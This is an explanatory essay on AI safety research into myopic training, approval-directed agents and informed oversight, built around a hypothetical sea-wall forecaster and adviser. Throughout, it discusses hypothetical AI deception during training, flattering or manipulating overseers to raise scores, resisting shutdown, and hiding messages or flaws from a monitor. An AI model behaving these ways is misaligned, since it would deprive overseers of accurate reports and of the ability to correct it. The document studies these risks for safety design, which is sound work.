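# Present-tense objectives about the distant future

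## When an objective is scored and what it is about

Developers train and test AI systems by scoring their outputs. The score usually arrives within seconds or at most a few weeks, and in training it determines which kinds of output become more frequent. The output can be about any date. For example, a language model can write about the sea level in 2080, and a grader can score the text the same morning. An objective of this sort is present-tense because its score is fixed when the output appears or soon after, regardless of what happens later. The objective's subject matter is the events and dates that the output describes, which may lie decades after the score.

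The gap matters to AI safety because some researchers try to make systems safer by training them to be short-sighted. If later events cannot raise a system's score, the score gives it no reason to manipulate those events. It is less obvious how this applies to a system whose task is about the distant future.

The running example is a coastal town with a sea wall. In 2026, the town asks an AI forecaster for the probability that the sea will overtop the wall (send water over its crest) before 2080, and asks an AI adviser what to build. The forecaster gives a number, and the adviser recommends, say, raising the wall by a metre. Both answers concern a period that will not end for more than fifty years.

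### Three questions about one score

An objective raises three questions: when somebody computes the score, which events determine it, and which events the output is about. People confuse these questions because the answers tend to coincide in ordinary life. For example, a weather forecaster predicts rain for tonight, and tomorrow her employer marks her on whether it rained tonight. In the sea wall case, the answers differ.

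| Case | What the system states | When the score arrives | What determines the score | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored now about now | Whether water is coming over the wall this afternoon | This afternoon | What an inspector sees at the wall | This afternoon |
| Scored now about 2080 | The probability that the sea overtops the wall before 2080 | This week | The judgment of a panel of engineers who read the forecast | The years up to 2080 |
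| Scored in 2080 about 2080 | The same probability | 2080 | Whether the sea overtopped the wall | The years up to 2080 |
| Scored later about the present | Whether the wall has a crack in its core today | In ten years, when contractors open the wall | What the contractors find | The wall's condition today |

A panel-scored forecast and an outcome-scored forecast can be the same number in the same report, and a reader who saw only the text could not tell which scheme had produced it. The schemes differ in what can change the score after the forecaster delivers the forecast. A storm in 2061 changes the outcome score but not the panel's score.

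The crack in the wall is the reverse case. The objective is about the present, but its score can change for ten years, during which the crack may widen or the town may lose its records. A system with that objective could gain from events a decade away, even though it writes only about today. So the date in the text is a poor guide to how far into the future a system's incentives extend.

A delay in scoring does not by itself determine what an objective is about either. The panel might take a year to reach its judgment and commission its own study. Its score would come later but still would not depend on what happened to the wall. The system would, however, have a year rather than a week in which it could benefit from influencing the panel.

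### Scoring a probability

The usual score for a single yes-or-no event is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 that the sea will overtop the wall. The score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

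The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they expected to earn a better mark. His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as scores that count only the error for rain. In his worked example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and gave the true rain frequency of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

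Squared error removes the temptation, as the sea wall shows. Let the forecaster believe that the probability is 0.2. If it states 0.2, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If it states 0 in order to sound reassuring, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20. A noncommittal 0.5 costs 0.25. In general, with belief *q* and report *p*, the expected penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

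The report has no effect on the second term, and the first term vanishes only when the report equals the belief.

A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A forecaster who quotes the distribution *P* receives the reward *S*(*P*, *x*) when the event *x* occurs, and *S*(*P*, *Q*) is the expected reward when *x* follows the distribution *Q*. The rule is proper if *S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for every *P* and *Q*, and strictly proper if equality holds only when *P* = *Q*. Scores here are rewards to maximize, so the Brier penalty takes a minus sign.

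This definition is hard to apply to the sea wall because the formula requires *x*, the event itself, and holds *Q* fixed whatever the forecaster reports. Brier had neither problem. His colleagues applied his score to rain forecasts for six-hour periods, so the answer came within hours, and no forecast could alter the weather. The town would have to wait until 2080 for *x*, and it may well rebuild the wall after reading the forecast, which would change *Q*.

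If the town wants a score this week, it must replace *x* with something else, and the panel's probability is an obvious candidate. Suppose the panel will settle on 0.3, and the town penalizes the forecaster by the squared distance from that figure. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.2 but foresees the panel's answer does best by stating 0.3. The penalty still rewards accurate prediction, but the forecaster is now predicting the panel's opinion, so the value of its forecast to the town depends on how good that opinion is.

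### How training uses a score

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard terms. A reward is a single number that the system receives after an action. A policy is the system's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Training changes this rule. An episode is a stretch of activity with an end, such as one game or one trip through a maze. The next episode starts independently of how the last one finished, and training adds up reward within each episode. For the town's adviser, an episode might be one recommendation or ten recommendations in successive years.

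Training can give less weight to later rewards within an episode. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step it is delayed. A reward fifty steps after the immediate one keeps about 60 percent of its weight when γ = 0.99, and about half of one percent when γ = 0.9. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the chapter calls such an agent "myopic".

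This setting is easy to misread because γ discounts by steps, not calendar time. The chapter points out that steps need not be fixed intervals of real time. Suppose an episode consists of a single recommendation, and the town gives the reward in 2080 according to how the wall has fared. That is the immediate reward and the only one, so γ = 0 leaves its weight unchanged. Setting γ to zero therefore does not make an objective present-tense, because that also depends on which events determine the reward.

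A value function estimates the total reward to expect from a situation, or from an action taken in it, if the system keeps following its policy. An action that brings little immediate reward can have a high value because it leads to situations with plentiful reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets much of its foresight this way. When γ = 0, the value of an action is just its immediate reward, so any foresight has to come from whoever sets that reward.

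That source of reward is the overseer, meaning the person, panel or model whose judgment supplies the score. Approval is the overseer's judgment of an action now, taking into account its expected later effects, and can itself serve as a training signal. Outcome feedback is a score based on what happened after the action. In the table, the engineers' mark is approval, and the 2080 score is outcome feedback.

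### What a system could gain by influencing events

Suppose first that the outcome-scored forecaster can affect the wall. At a true probability of 0.2, an honest report carries an expected penalty of 0.16. If the forecaster persuaded the town to build a higher wall, so that the probability fell to 0.01, and then reported 0.01, the expected penalty would drop to about 0.01. This would also help the town, but the forecaster could do slightly better by making sure that the wall failed and reporting 1, for a penalty of zero. The Brier score rewards predictability, whether or not the town floods.

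Neither manoeuvre improves the panel's score, because the engineers submit it before construction begins. Influencing the engineers could still raise it, for example through a flattering chart, a buried assumption, or an argument that sounds better than it is. The incentive is therefore to influence the panel during the week it sits, rather than the coast over half a century.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) formalize this contrast in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind. Their method trains an agent on each step's reward alone and includes an overseer's approval in that reward. They say that an agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. They prove that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive on the present state and reward and on every later state and reward in the episode, while an agent trained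 by their method has one only on the present state, reward and approval. The proof follows almost immediately from a diagram of what affects what, and it holds only if the approval does not use the action's actual consequences, since otherwise later events would affect the score.

The theorem also needs the training to ignore later scores. Suppose the adviser writes to the town every year and the panel marks each letter on arrival, so every mark is present-tense. Suppose also that this year's letter could argue for a friendlier panel. The argument would irritate the current engineers and lower this year's mark by 0.1 points, but it would add 0.2 points in each of the next five years. If training adds up all the marks at full weight, the argument gains 0.9 points overall. If γ = 0, only this year's loss of 0.1 points counts, and training discourages the argument. David Lindner, one of the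 paper's authors, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that training no longer carries future rewards back to the current action, so they do not encourage it.

This describes what the score rewards, which may differ from what a trained system will pursue. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee the behaviour. A system can also affect the distant future without being rewarded for it. If the town builds exactly what a panel-scored adviser recommends, the adviser will have shaped the coast of 2080 as much as any engineer, even though it earns no points for how the wall turns out.

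### Why long-range work needs a stand-in

Nobody can train the adviser on outcomes from 2080, because the training would not finish until then. Reinforcement learning also depends on repetition. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes how to estimate the value of a situation by averaging the returns that followed it, an average that becomes accurate as the number of visits grows. One sea wall gives one result in fifty-four years, and by then the climate, the town and the building methods will have changed.

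The same chapter warns against the obvious remedy of rewarding intermediate goals, and advises designers to reward only what they want accomplished. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may find ways to capture pieces and lose the game. In chess the advice is easy to follow, since every game soon ends in a win, a loss or a draw. For the sea wall it would mean giving no reward until 2080, so the town has to use some present substitute for the result it cares about, such as a panel's judgment, another model's forecast or the wall's condition after five winters. Any of these can be favorable without the town getting that result, much as a program can capture pieces without winning.

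Anyone who trains a system for long-range work is in the same position as the town and faces two questions. The first is whether a system with a present score and a distant subject is myopic. A panel-scored adviser trained at γ = 0 is myopic by the textbook's test. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimizes only for the current query and does not attempt to influence future outcomes. An adviser that recommends a higher wall for the sake of 2080 fits the first half of that description better than the second. The other question is what would make such a system safe. Its work is as far-sighted as its users can make it, so if it is safe, its safety must come from something other than short-sighted content.

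## Whether long-range forecasters and advisers count as myopic

Alignment researchers use "myopic" in many senses, and the town's two systems are myopic in only some of them. Which ones depends on how the systems are scored. As before, the forecaster's penalty is the squared distance between its forecast and the engineers' own probability, and the panel marks the adviser's yearly letters as they arrive. We also assume that the engineers seal their probability before seeing the forecast. Training uses γ = 0 for both systems unless otherwise stated.

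### The button

Much of the interest in myopia comes from a worry about deception. A system whose goals differ from its developers' might behave well throughout training so that training doesn't change those goals, then act on them after release. Such a system gives up reward now for something it values later. A system that never makes that trade should have no reason to deceive anyone.

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger illustrate the worry with a simple example, an agent that can press a button. Pressing it gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that refrains gives up the +1 to avoid the −10. This trade makes refraining a stand-in for deception, so Xu and Hubinger look for agents that reliably press the button.

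If the next episode counts as one step later, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ and refraining is worth 0. The agent presses when γ is below 0.1 and refrains when it is above. At γ = 0 it presses, and Xu and Hubinger call such an agent "time-limited myopic". They write of a "time discount rate of zero" but mean a discount factor of zero. (An economist's discount rate of zero would give later rewards their full weight.)

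An agent with γ = 0 still might not press. Suppose every agent after step 1,000 receives the −10, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it gives probability *p* to being past step 1,000, pressing has an immediate expected value of 1 − 10*p*, so it refrains once *p* exceeds 0.1. It might also refrain because it expects its past and future selves to choose as it does.

The adviser faces a version of the button choice when it could write a letter arguing for a friendlier panel, at the cost of a lower mark this year. If it leaves the argument out, it has in effect pressed the button. Most of its work involves no such choice. Suppose it recommends that the town spend heavily this year on a metre of wall that will matter in a storm in 2061. The town gives up something now for a later benefit, but the adviser gives up nothing, because the engineers like the letter and mark it highly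 the same week. An adviser that valued only this week's mark would recommend the wall, and so would one that valued a dry coast in 2080. The button test detects only trades among an agent's own rewards, so it can't show from this recommendation whether the adviser is myopic.

These two advisers would give different advice where the panel of engineers is wrong. If the engineers overrated a cheap design, the adviser that valued the mark would recommend it. The adviser that valued the coast might recommend a sturdier wall and accept a lower mark, for a benefit that would never show up in any mark. Training would discourage recommending the sturdier wall, but the town could not use such cases to tell the advisers apart unless it already knew where its engineers were wrong.

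### Steps, episodes and years

Hubinger distinguishes per-step myopia, in which a model tries to do well only on the current step, from per-episode myopia, in which it tries to do well over the whole current episode but disregards later episodes. In *AI safety via market making*, he proposes training one model to predict what a person will eventually believe about a question, and a second model to produce arguments that upset the prediction. He requires per-step myopia because a second model that looked ahead could present its evidence in small pieces and collect a reward for each.

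Suppose the town treats ten annual letters as one episode, and training adds up their marks without discounting later ones. A per-episode myopic adviser may then argue for a friendlier panel, since all the marks it stands to gain fall within the episode, while a per-step myopic adviser would not.

Hubinger also expects per-step myopia to be easier to verify than per-episode myopia, because an inspector need only find out whether a model does any multi-step optimization, rather than whether its planning stops at the episode's boundary. This advantage disappears with the adviser, because good advice about 2080 requires planning through decades of storms and repairs. An inspector would find multi-step optimization in any competent adviser, and would still have to determine whether that optimization served the wall or the adviser's later marks.

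A limit in calendar time works no better. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* uses "time-limited myopia" differently from Xu and Hubinger, to mean that the AI plans only within a fixed horizon. According to the post, nobody knows how to set that horizon, because a short one may make the AI useless and a long one may leave room for deception. The sea wall needs a horizon of more than fifty years, which is ample time for deception.

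A definition based on episodes also requires a definition of "episode". In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time, such as a chess game or a conversation, that developers have chosen to call an episode and reward at its end. The incentivized episode is the span after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. Its limits depend on which consequences can causally influence the gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the model. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode lasted at most six months, because nothing that happened after 1 July could affect an adjustment.

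Whether training rewards a system for looking further ahead depends only on the incentivized episode, because what a developer calls an episode has no effect on training. The town could call each letter an episode while its training procedure credited this year's letter with next year's mark. Real language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a developer might call each token an episode. But janus (2023) explains in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that in a transformer, the standard design for such models, later computations draw on earlier ones, and training adjusts the earlier ones to be useful later. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving the tower's location, even though the next word is almost certainly "is". Carlsmith warns that the details can be counterintuitive, since some algorithms that ignore reward in later episodes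 still learn to cooperate across them.

Comparing incentivized episodes also reveals a weakness in the γ = 0 definition. The definition counts a forecaster as time-limited myopic even if it waits until 2080 for its only score, which makes its incentivized episode more than fifty years long. The panel-scored forecaster and adviser have incentivized episodes of about a week.

Carlsmith considers a case very close to the adviser's. A company wants a model to pursue long-term profit, so it immediately rewards the model for actions that seem likely to produce it. The model may learn to aim at the reward itself. But if the company judges the actions well enough, the highest-scoring policy may be to actually optimize for long-term profit. Carlsmith grants that it is then natural to say that training directly pressures the model toward the long-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode"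 because the later profits do not cause the adjustments to the model.

In a footnote, Carlsmith considers a supervisor who could perfectly predict how many gold coins an action would yield. This supervisor would make exactly the same adjustments as one who waited and counted the coins. Carlsmith says the incentivized episode should then plausibly extend to the day the coins arrive, but he chooses to confine the term to ordinary causal influence. On his usage, the adviser's episode stays at a week however good the engineers are at predicting. This classification is correct about what can change the score, but as their predictions improve, it becomes less informative about what the adviser learns.

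### Causal channels and consequences

Myopia may be better defined by which causal channels a system optimizes through than by how far ahead it looks. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* describes systems that optimize through only some channels, with belief as the main example. When a belief and the world disagree, changing either one could make them match, but a good predictor changes only the belief.

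Demski connects this to the stop-gradient, a device used in training neural networks. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each of a network's parameters, θ. Suppose the parameters affect the loss in two ways, written *L*(θ, θ), where the first θ represents their effect on the quality of the current answer and the second represents the effect of that answer on later questions. An ordinary gradient includes both effects, but a stop-gradient treats the second θ as a constant, so training improves the answers and gives no credit for making later questions easier.

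Demski argues that supervised learning, in which a network learns to match given answers, has much the same effect without any special device. Suppose a network answers one question slightly worse to make a later question easier. Training penalizes the parts of the network that made the first answer worse, but the later success reinforces whichever parts took advantage of the easier question, and these may be different parts. Training therefore tends to remove the manipulation.

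The forecaster can lower its penalty by moving its number toward the panel's figure or by moving the panel's figure toward its number. Sealing the figure prevents the second. The adviser's case is harder because its letter reaches the engineers as a single text, so nobody can tell how much of their mark is for the plan and how much is for the flattery around it. Training can rule out the coast of 2080 as a way for the adviser to influence its mark, but the engineers can still be swayed.

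Demski himself considers the division between partial and full agency crude. He later proposed several definitions in *Defining Myopia*, but *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* concludes that none of them seems strong enough to prevent deception.

At Conjecture, an AI safety company, janus and colleagues trained four ordinary transformers and four with stop-gradients, which prevented training from shaping earlier computations for the benefit of later tokens. The models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The restriction reduced performance only slightly at the smallest size, but the loss grew with scale. janus gives no figures and warns against treating these informal experiments as strong evidence. The restriction removed only the incentive to prepare for later words, so the models could still reason about 2080 if that helped them predict the next word.

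janus splits myopia into three properties. A cognitively myopic model does not consider the future at all. A value-myopic model places no value on future states or rewards, so a value-myopic predictor values only the accuracy of its next prediction. A consequence-blind model chooses its actions without regard to their effects on the future. For example, predicting a chess player's next move may require thinking several moves ahead, so a good predictor of chess games is not cognitively myopic. It can still be consequence-blind, because its predictions cannot change games that are already over.

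Because its figure is sealed, the forecaster is in the same position as the chess predictor. The adviser is not consequence-blind if it picks its words for their effect on the panel or its plans for their effect on the coast. The town could make a consequence-blind adviser by training it to imitate letters that experienced coastal engineers had already written. Its advice would then be as far-sighted as theirs, but it would also reproduce their faults. As janus points out, a model can accurately predict power-seeking people without seeking power itself, and its output will still describe power-seeking actions. The assumption behind consequence-blindness weakens when developers train models on text produced by models.

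*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* describes a test for the property in which a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the present reward and raises the next one. The button has the same structure, so passing the test would not show whether the adviser values the coast.

A more drastic proposal changes how an agent reasons. Under lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), an agent assumes that its action has no effect on any other agent's decision or on its own later decisions. An LCDT forecaster could still match the sealed figure, but an LCDT adviser would be indifferent among all letters, because it would assume that none could change the engineers' marks.

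### Verdicts on the two systems

The definitions differ partly because some describe a training process and others describe the system that training produces. Xu and Hubinger explicitly use "myopia" to mean myopic cognition. They say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that nobody yet knows precisely what myopic cognition is. In Carlsmith's simple example of how training and its result can differ, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes, and the model learns to maximize gold coins over all time. The broader goal may earn just as much reward during training, and since nothing that happens after ten minutes affects that reward, later events don't push the model to drop the goal.

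The table therefore gives a verdict on the training if a definition of myopia concerns training, but if the definition concerns cognition, the verdict depends on what the system has learned.

| Definition | Forecaster | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (Xu and Hubinger) | Myopic: only the current penalty counts | Myopic: each letter earns only its own mark |
| Per-step myopia (Hubinger) | Myopic if it seeks only the lowest current penalty | Myopic if it seeks only this year's mark, but its planning for the wall makes this hard to verify |
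| Per-episode myopia, with ten letters or forecasts in an episode (Hubinger) | Myopic if it disregards scores after the tenth forecast | Myopic on the same condition, even if it cultivates next year's panel |
| Incentivized episode (Carlsmith) | About a week: no later event affects the adjustment | About a week, though the engineers' predictions shape the adjustment |
| Optimizes only for the current query and does not try to influence the future (Alignment Forum) | Myopic: it can answer without trying to change anything | Unclear: it answers one query, perhaps in order to change 2080 |
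| Optimizes through some channels only (Demski) | Yes: it can change its number but not the sealed figure | Partly: the coast cannot affect the mark, but flattery can |
| Cognitive myopia (janus) | Not myopic: it has to consider the years to 2080 | Not myopic, for the same reason |
| Value myopia (janus) | Myopic if it values only the accuracy of this forecast | Open: it may value the mark or the coast |
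| Consequence-blindness (janus) | Compatible: its report cannot change the target | Not blind: it chooses letters for their effects |
| LCDT (*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*) | Can do the task | Has no reason to prefer good advice |

The forecaster is myopic under most of these definitions, apart from cognitive myopia, which no useful long-range forecaster could satisfy. This depends heavily on the forecast staying sealed until the engineers have settled on their own figure. If they read it earlier, the forecaster could gain by persuading them, and it would have an incentive to attend to the effects of its output. The adviser's letter cannot be sealed in the same way, because the panel has to read it to mark it.

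### The dispute over the adviser

*Non-myopia stories* (2023) contains an argument that a system like the adviser is not myopic. The post defines a myopic model as one that cares only about what happens in the current training episode. In its example, an AI adds one feature to a company's software per episode, and a programmer scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract. During training, the AI learns to simulate a feature's release and count the simulated users, because features that do well in the simulation also please the programmer. On this argument, myopic training has given the AI non-myopic goals, because it now chooses actions for their expected consequences after the episode. The post credits the underlying point to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher.

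Others call the same arrangement myopic because no later event affects the reward. One example is Farquhar and colleagues' MONA method, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Here "myopic" describes how training uses the score, while the overseer who gives the score supplies the foresight.

The software example shows that the AI has learned to estimate user numbers, but not that it has a goal of increasing them. An AI that valued only the programmer's score would run the same simulation, because it needs to match the programmer's guess. It would abandon the simulation if the programmer began to reward something else, whereas an AI that valued having more users might not. As long as the programmer's guesses agree with the AI's, training cannot distinguish the two. For the same reason, the fact that no later event affects the reward does not show that the trained system is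 indifferent to later events.

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger suggests that a myopic agent could do far-sighted work, and could even be a good chief executive. The agent's objective would concern only its own output. For example, it might aim to produce whatever HCH would produce. HCH is an imaginary process in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of herself, who can consult further copies. The agent might reason at length about the distant future, but only to work out what HCH would say.

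Several replies to Hubinger's post dispute this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, answered that the far-sightedness lies in the work and the problem it solves, whatever the system's internal parts look like. John Wentworth restated the objection as saying that some problems inherently require long time horizons and that a myopic solver cannot solve them. Hubinger agreed that such problems exist but said a myopic solver could solve them. When another commenter, dxu, asked in what sense the solver would still be myopic, Hubinger replied that it would be non-deceptive, "the only sense that we actually care about". Taken alone, that reply makes safety part of the definition of myopia, so the definition cannot provide any evidence that a system is safe. The restriction to objectives about the system's own output is a better answer, because it can at least be stated without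 mentioning deception.

The commenter TekhneMakre narrowed the disagreement by asking which part of Hubinger's agent was myopic. Its training could be myopic even if its objective, behaviour and thinking all depended on understanding distant consequences. TekhneMakre argued that a system that thinks about distant consequences will by default come to pursue some of them, and will then almost certainly be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that thinking about distant consequences leads to pursuing them by default, but denied that it must. He also told Ngo that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with some other goal, which is why his plan includes tools for inspecting models during training.

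Both sides can agree that the adviser's training is myopic and that its thinking is not. They disagree only about how hard it would be to build an adviser that thinks about the coast of 2080 without coming to value some outcome there. The exchange contains arguments but no experiments, so it does not establish how often training would produce each kind of adviser. But Hubinger's concession means that even the defender of myopic agents does not expect a present-tense score alone to produce one.

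### Why the label guarantees so little

Even if everybody agreed that the adviser's cognition was myopic, that would not rule out any sequence of actions, because, as Xu and Hubinger point out, every sequence maximizes some myopic utility function. For any actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, the utility at each step *t* can be defined as 1 for taking *a*ₜ and 0 for anything else. An agent that maximizes only the current step's utility will then perform exactly that sequence.

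An agent that refuses to press the button may therefore still be myopic, if its goal at each moment is to leave the button alone. An adviser that argued for a friendlier panel in every letter could likewise be myopic, if its goal in each letter was to make that argument. Xu and Hubinger doubt that such cases will matter much in practice. They discuss a model whose goal is to do well in training, and they expect this goal to be more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and hard to reach by gradual improvement. Their doubt rests on a judgment about which goals training tends to produce, not on the definition of myopia.

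Anyone who claims the adviser is safe therefore has to specify what it is myopic about. If it maximizes only the panel's current mark, it will not sacrifice this year's mark for next year's, so it will not campaign slowly for a friendlier panel. It may still mislead the engineers this week, because that raises the current mark. If it has come to value the coast instead, the short span of its reward does not limit how far ahead it plans. The town would have to find out which of these advisers it had trained, and it could not learn that from γ or the length of an episode.

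## Agents rewarded by an overseer's present approval

The adviser gets its mark from engineers who judge its letter now. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a general design of this kind in 2014, which he called an approval-directed agent. Before each action, the agent would consider what its overseer would think of it. Most AI safety writers at the time assumed instead that an advanced machine would pursue a goal, and asked how to give it a good one.

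### How an approval-directed agent chooses

Christiano's example has a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, Arthur supposes that Hugh understands the situation and has a few hours to rate the action from 0 to 1. Hugh doesn't have to spend those hours, because Arthur only needs to predict the rating.

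Suppose the town tells an adviser that pursues a goal to minimize flood damage up to 2080. The adviser lists the possible plans, predicts the coast under each, calculates the damage and recommends the plan with the least. It might recommend demolishing the seafront, because that would leave no houses there to flood. An approval-directed adviser lists the same plans but predicts how the engineers would rate each one after careful thought. The engineers would reject demolition, so this adviser would not recommend it, even if nobody had told it that the town wanted to keep its houses.

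This adviser predicts what the coast will be like in 2080 only to estimate how the engineers will rate its advice. Hubinger's myopic agent would similarly reason about the future only to work out what HCH would say.

Because Arthur is uncertain about the ratings, their scale affects its choices. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. Arthur also thinks Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose he would give the detour 0.995 if the bridge were sound, since it adds only a few minutes, and 1 if it weren't. The detour's expected rating is then 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, which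 is higher than the 0.99 for driving across, so Arthur takes the detour.

### Preferences over a move and over a game

In an essay published on Arbital, a website with articles on AI alignment, Christiano calls approval-directed agents "act-based", along with imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. He uses the term because all three rely on the user's short-term preferences about what the agent should do next.

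He illustrates the idea with a machine choosing a chess move. A person can have a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (not losing the bishop) or the outcome of the game. The person may also want the win to bring respect to a research team, or want a fulfilling life. Preferences can also concern single steps in the reasoning that produces the move.

Hugh may approve of castling because he expects it to win the game, and he may want to win for the sake of his career. Approval therefore doesn't limit how far into the future the reasons for an act can extend. Christiano himself says it isn't clear what the key difference is between act-based agents and traditional rational agents.

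*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines approval as a function δ(*s*, *a*), where δ(*s*, *a*₁) > δ(*s*, *a*₂) if the overseer prefers action *a*₁ to *a*₂ in situation *s*. The paper's theory assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough that the action they approve of most at each step is also the best in the long run. This assumption is reasonable for a simple game, but the engineers would need to understand the coast very well to satisfy it.

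### The case for approval

One of the three premises in Christiano's case for the design is that people can correct errors as they occur. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, he gets a careless assistant, and he will probably notice. A machine with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, may have a reason to hide the mistake, since correction would stop it from achieving that goal. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's design, or even a better overseer, so the designers don't have to settle everything at the start.

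This premise is strongest where errors show up quickly. The engineers can correct a confusing letter next year, but if they misunderstand how the seabed moves, the error may not appear until 2061, after the town has poured the concrete.

The second premise is that overseers disapprove of resistance to correction. Suppose the town tells its adviser to shut down, and the adviser believes it could serve the town better by continuing. An adviser that valued a dry coast would have a reason to resist. An approval-directed adviser would shut down if it expected the engineers to rate shutting down more highly than continuing. Christiano argues in the Arbital essay that the agent doesn't need an accurate model of people for this, since even a vague one would predict that users don't approve of being killed. He describes a wide "crater" of good enough interpretations of human preferences around the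 right one. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, so they can gradually correct its remaining errors.

Yudkowsky objected that a machine predicting people might learn a rule such as "the human approves of whatever maximizes expected utility", but with a different notion of utility from the human's. It could then kill its users because the rule predicted that they would approve. Christiano replied that anyone would find this prediction comically bad, and that a capable predictor should at least detect its own uncertainty. Ryan Carey made a narrower objection in a comment on the essay. Actions drawn from what people normally do may well be safe when the model is slightly wrong, but an agent that searches for the highest predicted approval will tend to find unusual actions, which the model is most likely to be wrong about. Carey's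 objection is harder to answer because Arthur's procedure is a search for the highest rating.

The third premise is that nobody has to write down a goal for the far future. To judge a whole future, an overseer might have to settle what kind of society people should want centuries from now, but judging an action requires much less. Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the evidence the AI has and the time it has to think. By the same reasoning, the engineers need to know whatever the adviser knows about what the sea will do in 2080, but they don't need to know what will actually happen.

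### What the overseer can recognize

Arthur acts only on what looks good both to it and to Hugh, so its decisions are only as good as the weaker judge's. If the adviser discovers that a shingle beach would protect the town better than a wall, but the engineers would not see why even after long study, it will recommend the wall. Christiano accepts this limitation, writing that act-based agents "only have as much foresight as the user" and that this is partly why they are robust.

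He thinks the limit is less severe than it sounds. The user need only be fairly close to the AI in ability, and could spend days evaluating a decision the AI made in seconds. The user could also delegate the evaluation to trusted experts or get help from other act-based agents. He intends the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is now, when people will have better ideas about AI.

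Amplification is a systematic way to provide that help. A person breaks a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of the current AI, and combines the answers. This team is slower than one AI but should judge better. Developers then train a new AI on the team's judgments, and copies of the new AI assist the person in the next round. For the sea wall, one copy might check the storm records, another the concrete and a third the cost of repairs, while an engineer weighs their reports. The adviser would be trying to satisfy this whole team, so it could eventually become better than any unaided engineer without having to surpass its overseer.

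Debate uses the assistants as opponents. One AI proposes an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges the argument. The opponent earns its reward by pointing out the flaw in a plan for the wall, so the judge doesn't have to find it. In effect, the judge and the opponent together oversee the first AI.

Amplification works only if hard problems can be divided into parts that a person can put back together, and debate works only if the judge can recognize the better argument once both sides have made it. If good advice about the coast depended on a pattern that nobody could break into parts or explain, more assistants would not help. Uesato and colleagues mention both methods as possible sources of better approval but test neither. In their experiments, approval comes from a network that they had already trained on the true rewards, so the results don't show how well assisted people would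 judge.

### What the overseer does not know

A smarter overseer may still lack something the agent knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. Agent A produces an output *y*, whose true value is *U*(*y*), and B gives it a reward *B*(*y*). If *B*(*y*) is as good an estimate of *U*(*y*) as A could make, A does best by producing outputs of high true value. But while choosing *y*, A may have had thoughts that B didn't have, and then B's estimate can be worse than the one A could make.

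For example, A solves a Sudoku and gives B only some of the squares. B can find solutions of its own, but most don't match A's squares, so B can't tell whether A's squares belong to any full solution. The adviser could put the engineers in this position by recommending the first stage of a fifty-year plan. A low wall built now might be excellent or useless, depending on whether the later stages fit it.

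In another example, B wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't detect the messages. B has to give every picture the same score, so it can't reward A for leaving the messages out. A concealed weakness in a wall design would cause the same problem.

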